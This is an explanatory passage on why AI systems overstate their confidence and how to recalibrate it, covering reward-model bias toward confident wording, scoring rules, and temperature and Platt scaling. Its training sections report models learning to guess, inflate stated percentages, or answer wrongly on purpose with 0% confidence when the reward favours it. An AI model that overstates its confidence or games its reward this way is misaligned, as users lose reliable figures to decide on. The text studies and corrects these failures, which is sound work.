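
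These advisors exaggerated even though the client saw the result of every round and could easily catch their mistakes. They may have done so because an advisor whom the client ignores has little trust left to lose. Suppose the consultant in the earlier example could lose only 1 point of trust and gain 4. Sounding sure would then gain trust on average for any claim with more than a 20% chance of being right. According to the theory that Hertz and colleagues were testing, an advisor who already has the client's attention should understate their confidence to protect it, so concern for reputation can distort confidence in either direction. An advisor who cares more about looking competent now than about being trusted later may bluff even under a real threat of punishment.

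Reputation affects hedging too. In four studies in four languages, *Someone told me* found that people who chose to lie tended to add a phrase that distanced them from the claim. A human advisor's "I've heard that" may therefore be self-protection rather than an honest report of doubt.

An AI's lack of a stake therefore removes a deterrent, but it also removes a motive to exaggerate. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026) offers a useful comparison because its advisors had nothing to gain by persuading anyone. In one experiment, 203 people estimated how many animals were in a picture, and in the other, 213 people predicted state results in the 2020 US presidential election. Each participant then saw the estimate and confidence of an earlier participant, who had done the task alone, before revising their own.

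Their confidence still persuaded people, especially those who were unsure of their own answers. A confident peer raised the weight that unsure participants gave to advice by 0.12 in the picture task and 0.08 in the election task, compared with 0.05 in both tasks for confident participants. Unsure participants with a confident peer gave advice an average weight of 0.50 for the pictures and 0.37 for the election. Participants didn't learn whether the peers were right until the end, so they were relying on confidence alone.

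Gradassi and colleagues conclude that trusting confident people can be justified when their confidence is well calibrated and they want the same outcome as the listener, as members of a hiring committee usually do. It is riskier to trust someone who is selling a product, such as an influencer. The researchers advise people who feel unsure to consider the source's interests and check its claims.

Neither condition requires the source to have a reputation. A kitchen thermometer loses nothing by being wrong, but a cook who has checked it against boiling water can still sensibly trust it. Likewise, if an AI system has a good record on similar questions, its having nothing to lose is no reason to trust its confidence figure less. It matters much more when there is no record, because the user then has neither evidence from past results nor the reassurance that the source would suffer for bluffing.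 Training can also push a model to overstate its confidence, even without a human motive such as the wish to impress.

### Does the developer carry the stake?

When an AI is confidently wrong, its developer may lose customers, and a hospital that uses it may lose patients' trust. Perhaps users can rely on the AI's confidence figure because a company is publicly associated with it.

Some philosophers would say that what an AI loses by being wrong affects whether it is telling users anything at all. *AI assertion* argues that an entity can make assertions only if those it deals with can sanction it. It isn't obvious what sanctioning an AI would involve, and experimenters have faced the same problem. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) let participants punish a person who had acted on advice but not the advisor, partly because the results of punishing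 an AI might depend on how the experiment presented the AI and set up its payoffs. It is easier to imagine punishing the company behind the AI, but the company is only distantly connected to any individual answer.

If a bad answer drives away one client, a consultant with 20 clients loses about 5% of the business, while a company whose chatbot has 100 million users loses one hundred-millionth of its users. The consultant also knows the risk when deciding how sure to sound about an answer. The company made its decisions earlier, when it trained and tested the model, and usually nobody there sees the answer before the user does.

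A developer's stake can still have an effect, because losses add up. If overconfident answers drove away 2% of users, the developer would have a strong reason to make the system's figures less confident on average. That could improve calibration on common kinds of question, where the developer can see the problem. It protects someone with an unusual question much less, because the system could do very badly on that question without affecting the developer's business.

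The developer's loss also depends on users noticing mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI, and then answer those five again. The AI had previously argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI showed no loss of influence. It persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one, and the difference was not reliable.

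One of these experiments, by Jones and colleagues, also compared AI advisors with human ones and gave participants feedback. Participants followed the AI more often (83% against 65%), and a good record increased the AI's influence more than the human's. So people do reward an AI for being right when they can see that it was. The experiment varied how often the advisors were right, not how confident they sounded, so it doesn't show whether people punish a confident AI more than a hesitant one for being wrong.

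Users do complain about misplaced confidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorted users' reports of AI agents' failures, counted 237 complaints about unjustified certainty, or 3.6%. One user thought a confidently wrong answer was worse than none. But complaints put less pressure on any one developer because people can complain only about errors they find, and they may blame AI in general rather than the system that made the mistake. Developers also compete for attention, as the advisers in Hertz and colleagues' game did, and a company whose users prefer confident answers has a commercial reason to provide them.

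The institution that uses the system is sometimes better able to find out about its errors. A hospital can compare each pneumonia figure with the patient's eventual diagnosis, and it will hear from some of the patients it gets wrong. A radiologist who examines the scan and signs the report can also lose something if that one answer is wrong, but the signature adds little if the radiologist only copies the 87%. So before relying on a company's name, a user should ask who would find out if this answer were wrong, and what they would lose.

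### The user pays for the mistake

The user usually has the most to lose when a chatbot is wrong, which might be expected to make them careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated film called *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. To make the AI advice wrong, the researchers chose details that people rarely write about online and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered incorrectly. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad AI advice, not how often AI gives it. Three stronger models often answered correctly, though all three failed on the hardest question.

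In the first two experiments, participants had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. People without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for those who could ask the AI.

The other three experiments added a penalty for some participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third of these experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

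| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The penalty helped a little. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see the advice, they asked for it less often when money was at stake (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44, and 4.53 instead of 5.27) and got more answers right. In Studies 3 and 4, where the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people with AI declined to answer more often. But they still declined far less than people without AI, and they did much worse. The averages for Study 3 imply that people with AI lost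 about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

The confidence ratings in Study 2 help explain why the penalty didn't have a larger effect. Since a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they had a better than even chance. With money at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 37.7 out of 100 on average, and those with AI at 73.5. Someone who really had a 73.5% chance of being right would gain almost 5 cents per answer on average. So the participants with AI may have been responding sensibly to the penalty, but badly overestimating their chances because of the AI.

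The experiments had no human advisor, so a confident friend with the same wrong answers might have done as much damage. They also didn't vary how sure the AI sounded. Marcoccia and colleagues note that 10 cents is a modest incentive, and that bigger or reputational stakes might have more effect. It is also unknown whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses as much. With such an AI, answering would often be the better choice.

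Before looking at the AI's figure, a user can work out how sure they need to be. Suppose that following a right answer would save someone $50 and following a wrong one would cost them $950. Following the answer saves money on average only if the chance that it is right is above 950 ÷ (950 + 50), or 95%. An AI figure of 90% isn't enough, even if perfectly calibrated, because the user would lose an average of $50 each time. A human expert who shared that loss would have a reason to withhold the answer at 90% confidence. The AI will give the same answer whether a mistake costs the user $950 or nothing, unless someone has designed or told it to take the cost into account.

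## Finding out what training rewarded the model for saying

Human advisors can overstate their confidence to win clients. A language model has no clients to win over, but training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well, and those may include overconfident answers.

### How people's preferences can teach overstatement

Developers usually train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, many times over, and developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. A gap of 1 point between two scores represents about a 73% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 points about 88%. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

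If raters can't check the answers, the confidence heuristic may lead them to pick the one that sounds surer. The reward model will then learn to score confident wording higher. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models sound sure because raters reward what looks like knowledge. This process doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to copies of the same answer. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy better, even when people had rejected the answer. The team also found that chatbots' stated confidence was spread across the scale before preference training and mostly near the top afterwards.

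To check whether the reward was responsible, Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favor high confidence on answers people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. On school mathematics problems, a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model had a calibration error 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than one trained the usual way. This is fairly good evidence that the reward was the cause, though only for small, old models. The correction is also approximate, because people sometimes choose the wrong answer.

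*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias persists in five reward models, including some of the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think..."). When the correct answer was hedged instead, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

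Fein and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by finding and removing the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones. The reward models then tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they had got wrong and plain answers on those they had got right. But the researchers didn't train any chatbots with these reward models, so their results show that the pressure still exists but don't measure how much overconfidence it causes.

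*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes reward models that penalized hedges but also scored plain statements above emphatic ones. That suggests a bias against doubt more than a preference for emphasis. The review also cites a 2023 finding that preference training made token probabilities less well calibrated but stated percentages better calibrated. So a user can't assume that preference training always inflates the stated percentage.

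### When guessing costs nothing

Developers also train models on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The usual reward is 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This reward still favors guessing, even though no human rater is involved.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If errors cost nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing earns

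0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

so declining is better. In general, if a wrong answer costs L points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L). A penalty of 3 makes the threshold 75%, and a penalty of 0 makes it 0%. This is the same arithmetic as the consultant's decision about whether to sound sure, with training points in place of a client's trust.

Tests of finished models have the same flaw. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models tested on factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

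The team then tried a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it also cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%, judging by the scores that Kalai and colleagues report. Most users would probably prefer the model with the safeguard, but a developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject it.

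Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did, the four models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero on average without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### A score that rewards the true probability

Rewarding "I don't know" helps a model decide whether to answer, but doesn't teach it to report 60% confidence when it has a 60% chance of being right. Developers can train for that with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they report the probability they actually believe.

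The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared gap is smallest when q equals p. So the best report is the true probability.

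Now suppose that the reward also includes a small bonus for sounding sure, equal to b times the stated probability. The average reward becomes

bq − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Raising q pays until the extra bonus no longer covers the extra penalty, which happens at q = p + b/2, or at 100% if that is lower. With b = 0.4, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right gets the highest reward at a stated 80%:

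| Stated probability | Average Brier penalty | Bonus | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Real reward models don't contain a fixed bonus like this one, and nobody outside a company is likely to know how large the equivalent would be. But the example shows how a modest preference for confidence can distort a reward that otherwise favors honest probabilities. The bonus also reduces discrimination, because the model now states 100% for every answer with a true probability of 80% or more.

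### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Developers therefore need to reward correctness too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score. If the model states its true probability p, its average reward is

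p − p(1 − p) = p²

The average reward always increases with p, the chance that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its honest confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. When rewarded only for correctness, the model got 63.0% right, with a calibration error of 0.37, and its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1%, calibration error fell to 0.03, and a right answer had a 69% chance of being given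 higher confidence than a wrong one.

Asking the correctness-trained model to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with the reward for correctness alone. This is a large improvement, but the model's probabilities were still much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question than on familiar ones.

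The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, the average reward for an honest report becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The model then does better on hard questions by being wrong on purpose and claiming no confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether this happens in practice. These are a small model's accuracy rates on questions like those Damani's team used:

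| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being right. Some of the models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, including on questions they could have got right, though on a hard question a user might prefer "Unknown" to a guess. The effect depended on the material. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier penalty barely changed accuracy.

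Tan and colleagues also found that models trained only for correctness tended to be the most overconfident. So a developer who rewards only correctness can improve a model's accuracy but give users worse confidence figures than a different reward would have produced.

Users differ in how serious an error is for them. One way to allow for this is to average the reward over every possible threshold for answering, from 0% to 100%, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. This gave the same formula that Damani's team had used. A model trained with it states its confidence as a percentage, which each user can compare with their own threshold, such as the 95% in the example of the $950 mistake. On hard mathematics problems, leaving out the least confident answers improved the ratio of right to wrong answers more for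 their small model than for GPT-5, but the small model had an advantage because it had trained on mathematics.

The other approach is to put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Wu and colleagues tried this too, but their model declined about as often whatever the threshold was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in the training method that compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half of the answers are wrong and half decline. With a penalty of 3, the rewards are −3 and 0, and the method turns them into −1 and +1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, which also become −1 and +1, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

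He and colleagues removed the division and adjusted the rewards to keep training stable. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the request, but it still fell short when asked for 90% accuracy.

A good reward can also fail because the model rarely states low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before this kind of training. Training can't reinforce a confidence of 40% if the model never states it. Even after one of the models was trained with the combined reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one,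 while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, the team first showed the model examples across the whole range of confidence. If it had solved a question in 40% of its attempts, the examples paired a right answer with 70% confidence and a wrong one with 20%. Adding this stage before training with the combined reward cut average calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects.

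### Does training take the place of a social motive?

Rewards in training can make a model overstate its confidence, as social motives do in people, but they aren't the only cause. Before Damani and colleagues applied any reward, their model had trained only to predict text. It was already badly overconfident, with 39.7% accuracy on the main task and a calibration error of 0.53. It may have picked up the habit from human writing, in which case some of its overconfidence came indirectly from people who had reputations to think about.

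Preference training can add to this by favoring answers that sound sure. The advisers in Hertz and colleagues' study exaggerated their confidence to win a client's attention, and a chatbot trained on raters' choices can end up exaggerating because raters preferred answers that did. Training for correctness needn't reward a high percentage, but it doesn't penalize one either. Like a consultant who faces no consequences for bad advice, the model loses nothing by attaching a high percentage to a wrong answer.

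Some research has looked for the effect inside models. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes training 50 models to pick a particular word over others, a choice with no right answer. An internal signal linked to confidence became stronger when the models picked that word, and artificially boosting the signal raised their stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation in stated percentages to a small group of internal components that didn't track whether the answer was right. All the models in that study had been trained further after learning to predict text, but the study didn't test whether the further training caused the inflation.

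An AI's lack of a social motive is no reason to trust its stated probability more than a person's confidence. But a developer can change the reward and retrain the model much more easily than anyone can remove an advisor's wish to keep a client. Most of these experiments used small models whose training outsiders could control, so it's still unclear how much each stage of training contributes to overconfidence in the leading commercial models.

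### How a user can tell

A user can start with the developer's documentation. To be useful, it needs to explain whether the developer scored the model's stated percentages against actual results during training, which subjects the training covered, and how well calibrated the model was on other subjects. A phrase like "trained to be honest about uncertainty" gives none of this information. If the documentation is vague, the user can try three tests.

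One test is to compare a model's confidence on easy and hard questions with known answers. Suppose it gets 18 of 20 easy questions right and 8 of 20 hard ones, and its average stated confidence is 96% on the easy questions and 91% on the hard ones. Its accuracy fell by 50 points but its confidence fell by only 5, which suggests that nothing in its training made the percentage follow the difficulty of the question. Averages of 88% and 45% would suggest that training had rewarded calibration, or that someone had corrected the figures afterwards. Twenty questions of each kind are enough to reveal a gap this large, but too few to reveal a small one.

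Another test is to state a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues did. The user can ask the hard questions once with no penalty, and again with 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If the model answers all 20 both times and gets 8 right, its second score is 8 − 36 = −28, whereas declining every question would have scored 0. A model that has learned to account for penalties should decline many more questions the second time.

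The third test works even if the user doesn't know the right answer. The user asks, in separate conversations, how likely each of several incompatible answers is to be right. If the model gives an 85% chance that a treaty was signed in 1912 and a 70% chance that it was signed in 1915, the total is 155%, which is at least 55 points too high. Damani and colleagues ran a similar check on their model's own competing answers. After training with the combined reward, the totals were close to 100% on the kind of question the model had trained on, but above 100% on other kinds.

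None of these tests can identify the cause of a bad result, since preference training, correctness-only training and imitation of human text can all produce one. A good result applies only to the kind of question tested, so someone who wants to use the model for tax advice should run the tests with tax questions.

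## Recalibrating the figure before relying on it

When those tests show that a model's percentages are too high, recalibration provides better ones by adjusting each percentage to match how often answers with that percentage have been right. It doesn't require access to the model's training, so a hospital or a careful user can recalibrate someone else's system.

### Fitting and testing a correction

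Suppose an accountant wants to use a language model for tax questions. She collects 400 questions of the kind her clients ask, gets the model to answer each one with a stated percentage, and checks the answers. She sets 200 cases aside. The other 200 look like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 66 | 60 | 91% |
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 80% | 54 | 36 | 67% |

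On a plot of success rate against stated confidence, a well-calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. This model's points lie below it, so the model is overconfident. She could correct the model's figures directly from the table, but it has no row for 85%, and each row depends on only a few dozen answers. A formula can use all 200 answers and cover the confidence levels missing from the table.

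The simplest common formula is temperature scaling. It converts the stated probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and divides by a number T, called the temperature:

corrected log-odds = stated log-odds ÷ T

For a stated 90%, the odds of being right are 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and the log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.20. If T is 2, the corrected log-odds are 1.10, which means odds of 3. Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), so the stated 90% becomes 75%. In the same way, 99% becomes 91% and 80% becomes 67%, which is what the accountant's table requires. (Real results never fit this neatly.)

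A T above 1 pulls every figure towards 50%, so a stated 20% would rise to 33%. A T below 1 pushes figures away from 50%, which corrects underconfidence. To choose T, software can try many values and keep the one with the lowest calibration error. No T will change a stated 100%, because its odds are infinite. One fix is to replace it with 99.9% first.

The accountant then tests T = 2 on the 200 cases she set aside. If the AI stated 90% confidence for 80 of those answers, the correction lowers that figure to 75%, so about 60 should be right. Finding 57 right would be well within chance variation, but finding only 45 would suggest that the correction had fitted random variation in the first sample.

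### Why the correction doesn't help find the wrong answers

Temperature scaling changes calibration but not discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order. If it lowers one answer from 90% to 75% and another from 80% to 67%, the first still ranks above the second. If the accountant has time to check only the half of the answers with the lowest figures, she will check the same ones as before. The chance that a right answer has a higher figure than a wrong one also stays the same.

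*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) illustrates recalibration with two models that judged whether one thing directly causes another. Raising the temperature cut one model's calibration error and changed the other's less. Discrimination stayed nearly the same for both models, and the adjustment didn't correct any wrong answers.

The correction can still change what a user does. In the earlier example of the $950 mistake, following an answer was worthwhile only if it had more than a 95% chance of being right. A stated 99% is above that threshold, but correcting it with T = 2 lowers it to 91%. The stated figure would have to be above 99.7% for the answer to be worth following.

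### When one number isn't enough

Temperature scaling can't move a figure from one side of 50% to the other, which is a serious problem for a model that is usually wrong and always sounds sure. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models on school science questions and on questions designed so that common misconceptions lead to wrong answers. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was the highest the search allowed. The smallest model got only 22.4% of the misconception questions right, so its calibration error was still 28.3 points after temperature scaling lowered its figures almost to 50%.

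Platt scaling solves this by adding a second adjustable number:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1.5 turns a stated 90% into 40%. The method cut the smallest model's error on the misconception questions to 6.0 points. On the science questions, it cut the same model's error from 49.7 points to 2.2, but a right answer still had only a 52% chance of getting a higher figure than a wrong one. The corrected figures showed that the model was right about a third of the time, but they barely helped identify which answers were right.

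A more flexible method, isotonic regression, fits steps that can only stay level or rise. It can correct irregular errors, but it gives the same value to every figure on a step. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and sometimes to one. It can therefore remove differences that help a user decide what to check.

### How many cases are enough?

Small samples are noisy. If answers with a certain figure are right 75% of the time in the long run, a sample of 20 will usually have a success rate between 56% and 94%. With 200 answers, the range narrows to between 69% and 81%.

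Temperature scaling needs less data than Platt scaling because it adjusts one number instead of two. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared the two methods on a model that makes several types of decision. With ten checked cases of each type, temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error to 8.9 points, but with 320 the error was still 7.8. Platt scaling did better from 40 cases upwards and reached 4.6 points with 320. Temperature scaling is therefore a reasonable choice with a few dozen cases, and Platt scaling with more.

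A method can also work on average but fail a particular user. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) tested a text classifier that was meant to keep a guarantee 90% of the time. With 20 labelled examples per language, it did so 90.4% of the time on average, but that rate typically varied by 6 points between sets of examples. With 200 examples, it varied by 2 points.

It takes even more cases to prove that a system is safe to use without review. Shen looked for a confidence threshold above which a model's answers would be wrong less than 10% of the time, with 95% assurance. No model passed on either set of questions, although the best one got only 8.2% of the science questions wrong. Shen had only 200 cases for setting each threshold, which was too few. If a system makes 16 errors in 200 answers, its observed error rate is 8%, but its true rate could plausibly be nearly 12%.

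### When the questions change

A correction applies to the kind of question used to fit it. For one of Shen's models, Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on the misconception questions. A stated 90% therefore becomes about 91% after correction on the science questions and about 56% on the misconception questions. Shen also took thresholds that kept errors below 20% on the science questions and applied them to the misconception questions. Errors exceeded 20% for all five models tested and reached about 50% for one.

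A change of language can matter as much as a change of subject. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that the calibration error of Meta's LLaMA3 averaged 4.6 points in English and 23.1 points in other languages. Someone who tested it only in English would conclude that it hardly needed correcting.

Some changes are harder to notice. When *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* set its thresholds on one published part of a dataset and tested them on another, the guarantee held only 79.8% of the time for Moroccan Arabic. When it pooled the two parts and split them at random, the guarantee held 90% of the time. The accountant's random split could hide a change in the same way. Both halves come from the same set of questions, so the test can't show whether next year's questions will be different. She would learn more by fitting the correction on older questions and testing it on the most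 recent ones.

Calibration can also change with the difficulty of the questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, but they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one task, the models guessed the age at which someone would die and gave, on average, a 34.2% chance that the guess was within one year. The chance based on life tables was 9.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, most of the models were underconfident.

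Suppose the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time on hard questions and 95% on easy ones. A correction fitted on the hard questions lowers 90% to 75%, which increases the error on easy questions from 5 points to 20. In the age task, where the researchers could vary difficulty precisely, this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones was much weaker in models trained to reason before answering. All 11 models are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

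### Errors that cancel out

A correction can pass its test and still be wrong for almost every question. Suppose that 40 of the accountant's 80 answers with a stated probability of 90% were about income tax and 40 were about inheritance tax. The model got 38 of the income tax answers right (95%) and 22 of the inheritance tax answers right (55%). That is 60 out of 80 overall, which matches the corrected figure of 75%, but this figure is 20 points too low for income tax and 20 points too high for inheritance tax.

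Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built a method for finding groups of questions on which a model is miscalibrated, without defining the groups in advance. It learns to place questions with similar calibration errors near one another, then averages the errors in each area. In tests on 12 language models and four sets of questions, they often found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others, though some models had much the same bias throughout. Correcting each area separately reduced calibration errors where temperature scaling and isotonic regression were less effective.

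A user can do a simpler version by grouping the checked cases by topic, language or difficulty and comparing success rates at the same stated confidence. But every split leaves fewer cases in each group. With 40 answers on inheritance tax, the accountant can tell that 90% is far too high, but not whether the right figure is 45% or 65%.

### Does trained calibration carry over to new tasks?

A developer can also train the model to state better percentages, so each user wouldn't have to fit a correction. The last section described doing this with rewards. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on chosen examples.

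Researchers asked two models each training question several times and recorded how often the answers agreed. They then worked out how often answers at each level of agreement were right, and trained the models to state that percentage. For instance, if answers that agreed nine times out of ten were right 70% of the time, the model would learn to state about 70% for them. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, after training on three sets of questions together.

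| Test questions | Used in training? | Calibration error before | After | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | Yes | 61 points | 4 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | Yes | 75 points | 6 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Trivia | Yes | 42 points | 8 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 10 points | 18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine | No | 23 points | 18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
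| Law | No | 33 points | 20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

None of the test questions were used in training, but those in the first three rows came from the same sets as the training questions. Calibration improved greatly in those rows, improved much less in law and medicine, and got worse on common misconceptions.

Discrimination improved everywhere, which temperature scaling can't achieve. The training taught the model to reflect its own consistency in the percentage. When Steyvers and colleagues left out the step that matched agreement to actual success, discrimination was about the same but calibration error was 27 points higher.

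Training a model to state percentages also didn't make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training it on that choice didn't improve its percentages. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks reduced its calibration error to 15 points each in medicine and law. Its error on questions about common misconceptions was 13 points, still higher than before any training.

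So even a model trained for calibration may need a formula on top, fitted to the user's own kind of question.

### Is this a real difference from human advisors?

A formula can correct a person's forecasts too. If a consultant's 90% claims come true 75% of the time, T = 2 works as well for the consultant as for the model. In practice, though, the accountant can get 400 answers from a model in an afternoon, while a consultant might take years to make 400 checkable predictions. A consultant who discovers that a client reads every 90% as 75% may also start claiming 99%. A fixed version of a model won't adjust its answers this way, although a new release can make the correction obsolete.

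People may not need a formula if they can learn to correct an advisor in their heads. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people and an AI. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour the AI thought was more common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and different groups saw different confidence scales:

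| AI's confidence scale | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best rule was to believe it only when its confidence was above about 75%. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the same kind of formula as Platt scaling, except that its two parameters change with experience. According to their model's average values, when the overconfident AI stated 60% confidence in an answer, participants judged that answer about 70% likely to be right at first and about 32% likely by the end.

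The reversed scale, on which low confidence meant that the AI was probably right, was much harder to learn. Using a cutoff of 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, the researchers classed 44% of that group as not having learned it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People seem able to learn that an advisor's figures are too high or too low, but many can't give up the assumption that more confidence means a better answer.

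The task was unusually favourable to learning. Using only the AI's confidence, a perfect judge could have told its right answers from its wrong ones with 97% accuracy, whereas the stated percentages in Shen's tests were often little better than chance at separating the two. Participants also got immediate feedback and had no opinion of their own to defend.

Zonca and colleagues found a weaker correction in a study where participants did have their own opinions. Participants adjusted for advisers who were generally too confident, but the study's estimates imply that they made only about 40% of the best adjustment. Among equally accurate advisers, one whose average confidence was 20 points higher still got about 0.06 more weight. Participants could estimate the advisers' average accuracy and confidence fairly well, but didn't correct enough for the gap between the two.

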